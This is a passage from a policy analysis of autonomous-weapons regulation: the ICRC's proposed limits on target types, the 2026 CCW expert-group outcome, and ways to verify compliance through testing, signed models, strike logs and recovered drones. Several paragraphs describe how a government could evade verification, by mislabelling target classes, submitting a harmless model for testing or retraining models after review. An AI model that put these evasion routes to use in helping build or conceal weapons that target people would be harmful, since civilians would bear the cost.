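The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) contains the most specific proposals on target types. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and any others whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

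The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would restrict those it would not prohibit to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object between launch and impact. The ICRC also wants to limit the area, duration and situations of use.

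The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. They might kill civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Police forces might also acquire them, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that, without a ban, armed groups and criminal organisations could get such weapons more and more easily.

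The table applies the two proposals on target types to some of the classes reported for the Ukrainian ZIR kit and the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia.

| Class in the target profile | Ban on targeting people | Restriction to military objectives by nature |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Tank, air defence system | Allowed, even with a crew inside | Allowed |
| Truck, car, minivan | Allowed | Forbidden if the class includes civilian vehicles |
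| Propane tank | Allowed | Forbidden |

The restriction to military objectives by nature would probably hinder armies more than the ban on targeting people. Ukraine's AI-enhanced drones attack cargo trucks, fuel tankers and railway wagons far behind the front. An army truck is arguably a military objective by nature, but a model with one class for all trucks can't distinguish army trucks from civilian ones. An enemy could also move its supplies in civilian trucks. The other side could still attack those trucks, but a person would have to choose each one.

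### Whether existing law is enough

The United States and Russia are among the states that consider existing law sufficient. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions, claimed that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm, and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. This account relies on an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

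Supporters of this view can point out that the law already forbids attacks on civilians and surrendering soldiers, whatever the weapon. General rules also cover technology that nobody has foreseen, while a list of permitted targets may go out of date. And a government that ignores the existing rules may well ignore new ones.

The weakness of this argument is that states and lawyers disagree about what the existing rules require, including when someone must verify an autonomous weapon's target. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the operator must complete this verification before launch. Sari argues that this is impossible, because the duty applies to the particular object attacked and nobody knows which object that will be until the weapon has found it. On his account, verification includes gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful and establishing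 which object it is. A commander who selects "tank" as the target type has settled much of the legal question before launch, but has not established that the object the weapon finds is a tank.

Restricting targets to military objectives by nature would reduce what the software has to determine, whichever reading is right. It would also match much of what armies already do. Sari notes that armed forces have so far used automated weapons, such as the American Phalanx gun, mainly against missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. The restriction would mostly affect newer weapons that look for vehicles on roads.

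States have already accepted that they should limit target types. A 2023 report by the CCW's expert group called for these limits, and for limits on the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). States disagree about whether a treaty should name the permitted types or each state should choose its own.

### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

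The expert group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report sets out "elements" of a possible instrument but leaves open whether it would be binding. The elements include a description of autonomous weapons, a requirement for human control and judgement, and measures to reduce risk and assign responsibility.

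Before the group adopted the description, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out how the group understood it. The United Nations has published an automatic transcript. Whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, whatever its main purpose. Like the June draft, the description leaves out systems whose users have determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. That exclusion does not cover class lists, where the user chooses a class of targets and the system picks the object.

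A crew that selects "truck" from a menu has therefore not chosen its target in this sense. A drone like the Saker Scout would probably count as autonomous because it can attack without approval, even though it reportedly did so rarely. A drone that could gain this capability through a software update is a less clear case.

The agreed text probably does not restrict target types in the way the ICRC wants. According to the ICRC, the July draft did not ban targeting people and no longer included the December 2025 draft's restriction to military objectives by nature. The chair's summary of the final report mentions neither provision, and in November the ICRC was still calling for a ban on targeting people.

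States also weakened the text in the last week of talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version omits design and development, as well as predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Engineers settle the class list during design and development, and investigators need traceability to find out which model a weapon was running. The ICRC had called the requirements on predictability and traceability essential.

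Some of these changes came from disputes over wording. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, the chair says he removed one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies treaty language, and "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which had covered manufacturing among other things.

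### Two more years of talks

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A News quotes an ICRC statement that 163 states support this call. The resolution is not binding. The committee decides by majority, so a few opponents could not block it.

Before the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

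The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and must recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

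The new mandate goes further than the old one, which covered only elements of an instrument. But the consensus rule has not changed, so the states that opposed binding rules in 2026 can block them again in 2028. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia have joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of this one too.

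### What an inspector would need to see

Even if governments agreed on both of the ICRC's limits on target types, compliance could be hard to check. An inspector can usually identify an anti-personnel mine from its fuse and size, but a drone that attacks tanks can have the same airframe, camera, computer and even neural-network backbone as one that attacks people.

The class list alone would not show whether a weapon breaks the ban. A drone may have a "person" class so that it can break off an attack when people are near the target, and banning the class would make such a drone more dangerous. The ICRC's wording sensibly refers to the target profile instead, but the same model could then be legal or illegal depending on one setting, which a crew might change in seconds.

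A weapon could attack people without having a class called "person". Its target profile might include "motorcycle", and attacking a motorcycle nearly always means attacking its rider. An engineer could also label training images of soldiers as "equipment 7". An inspector would therefore need the model, the target profile and a way to test what the model puts in each class, as well as some assurance that the drones in use carry the same files.

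### Legal review and testing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. States carry out these reviews themselves, and the protocol does not oblige them to publish the results or let outsiders check them.

A legal review can still prevent honest mistakes. A lawyer who asks what the class "truck" covers may learn that it includes fire engines, and can insist on a change before the army buys the weapon. A review is a much weaker check on a government that wants to attack people, because that government also appoints the lawyers.

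Outsiders are unlikely to get much access. Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2 and is not a party to the protocol, joined the September consensus on several conditions, including that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. It also said that each state should review weapons according to its own obligations.

Testers can learn a good deal without source code or training data. They need a *frozen* version of the system, in which the weights, class list, threshold and target profile all stay fixed. They can then show it pictures of people and civilian vehicles and count how often it reports a target. If p is the true share of such pictures that the system would wrongly match, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n independent pictures is:

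(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A system that makes no mistakes on 3,000 pictures therefore very probably has an error rate below 0.1 per cent. A drone would need roughly that rate to reach 95 per cent precision on a road where 2 per cent of vehicles are military. Testing to that standard for each of ten kinds of civilian vehicle in each of four seasons would take 120,000 pictures, and neighbouring video frames would not count as separate pictures.

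The result applies only to conditions like those in the test pictures. It also holds only if the army gave the testers the model it actually uses. A government that wanted to cheat could submit a harmless model for testing and load a different one before launch.

### When the model changes after the review

Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes static systems, which learn only from fixed training data, from systems that keep learning after deployment. Certification shows that a system met certain requirements under specified conditions at one time. If the system keeps learning in combat, that evidence becomes less and less relevant. An enemy could also use camouflage and deception to influence what the system learns.

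The article does not claim that any drone in Ukraine already learns in this way. But engineers retrain the models between flights, which causes the same problem more slowly. Project Maven's team changed its software six times in about eight days during its first deployment. If a legal review had taken two weeks, the version under review would have been replaced before the review ended.

Article 36 does not specify how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. Fully reviewing every update would make quick retraining impossible, but an army that never repeated the review could end up using a model no lawyer had reviewed. A workable compromise might be to repeat a fixed set of tests after every update and require a full review when engineers add a class or change the target profile. The tests would have to cover both old and new conditions.

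An update can change what the weapon attacks even if the class names stay the same. Suppose engineers add pictures of pickups with machine guns to the class "military truck" to improve recall. The updated model may start to label ordinary pickups as military trucks too, and a lawyer who compared only the old and new class lists would find no difference.

Classes defined at run time are harder to review. A user of an open-vocabulary model can create a forbidden target profile by typing "soldier", without changing the model's weights. Blocking that word would not help much, because the user could type "man in green clothes" or load a photograph instead. Reviewers would probably have to approve a fixed list of wordings, which would make the system similar to a closed-set model for legal purposes.

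### Signed software and strike logs

Engineers can make it harder to swap models after a review. A standard formula turns any file into a short number called a *hash*, which changes if someone alters even one of the model's weights. The reviewer signs the hash of the approved file with a secret key, and the weapon's computer checks the signature before it loads the model. If the file has changed, the check fails.

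The signature has to cover the class list, threshold and target profile as well as the weights. For an open-vocabulary model, it also has to cover the typed names and sample pictures. If it covered only the weights, a crew could add "soldier" to the list and still pass the check.

Signing works best against a crew that wants to add its own classes, or an enemy who tampers with the software. It does little to restrain the government that holds the key, because that government can sign any model it likes. An international body could hold a second key, so that no model would run without its agreement, but few governments are likely to accept needing outside permission to update their weapons during a war. An army could also replace the computer with one that does not check signatures.

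*Strike logs* record what a weapon did and who approved it. Before launch, the crew's equipment could store the target profile, the search area, the name of the person who authorised the attack and a hash of the model. In flight, the drone could add the picture, label and confidence score of the object it chose. Investigators could then find out whether a wrong label, a loose target profile or a steering fault caused a particular death.

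The drone would have to send the in-flight record before it exploded. A compressed picture and its label might take up 100 kilobytes, which a modest radio link can send within a few seconds. A drone without a link could not send the record, so it would be missing for many of the strikes that nobody watched. The record made before launch would survive and would show whether the target profile included people, but it would not identify the object that the drone hit.

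The army would keep the log and could rewrite or withhold it. It could make later changes detectable by sending a hash of each day's log to a neutral organisation, which would learn nothing about the contents. If investigators obtained the log, they could calculate its hash and compare it with the one the organisation held. The check would still depend on the army recording events truthfully and handing over the log when asked.

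### Recovered computers

Examining wreckage is the only one of these checks that does not need the cooperation of the army that launched the weapon. Ukrainian investigators did this with the unencrypted modules from Zaporizhzhia. With an intact copy of a model, a laboratory could run it on pictures of soldiers, civilians and vehicles to find out what the model assigns to each class, even if the class names were misleading.

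This source of evidence may not last, because armies have a good military reason to encrypt the files, which would make them much harder to read. An enemy who can study a model can look for ways to hide things from it, as people in Zaporizhzhia have tried to do with propane tanks. A treaty could require armies to leave their models readable, but then an enemy could study the model in any drone it captured.

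Recovered drones are also a poor sample, because most drones that work as intended blow up. The investigators usually belong to the other side, so the accused government can claim that they altered the files. If that government had digitally signed the model, a valid signature could help settle the dispute, because the other side could not have forged it without the secret key. But a government that wanted to deny its strikes could leave its files unsigned.

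Even good evidence comes after the attack, when it can support a prosecution or embarrass a government but does not stop the next launch. One recovered module could show that some drones had a target profile forbidden by a treaty, but finding ten modules without such a profile would not show that the rest of the stockpile complied.

### Controls on chips

Supplier countries can restrict chips without waiting for consensus in Geneva. But Nvidia's Jetson Orin module has reached Russian weapons even though the company says it does not sell the module in Russia. Second-hand modules are cheap and hard to trace.

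The module is cheap for a state. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, most of them presumably without it. Fitting one to every drone, at 300 dollars each, would have cost about 660,000 dollars for the month. If smuggling tripled the price, the total would be about 2 million dollars, which would not stop a government at war. Controls could still cause delays, especially if suppliers investigated large orders and resellers.

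Chip controls also do not limit target types. A computer that can run a detector for tanks can run one for people, since the models need nearly the same number of calculations. The controls affect drones equally whether or not they would comply with the ICRC's proposals, and they affect navigation and lock-on, which can use the same module.

Russia could turn to weaker computers if the supply of Jetson modules shrank. Many cheaper chips could run a small detector, though perhaps more slowly. The drones would probably recognise targets less well, which might persuade some commanders to keep a pilot in charge. Drones launched without a pilot in charge would make more mistakes.

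Exporters could check who buys finished weapons and complete guidance kits more easily than they could track a cheap module. Armenia asked the expert group to address the transfer and possible diversion of autonomous weapons, but the revised draft of September 2026 left this out. Export controls would not reach countries that build their own drones and train their own models, as Russia and Ukraine do.
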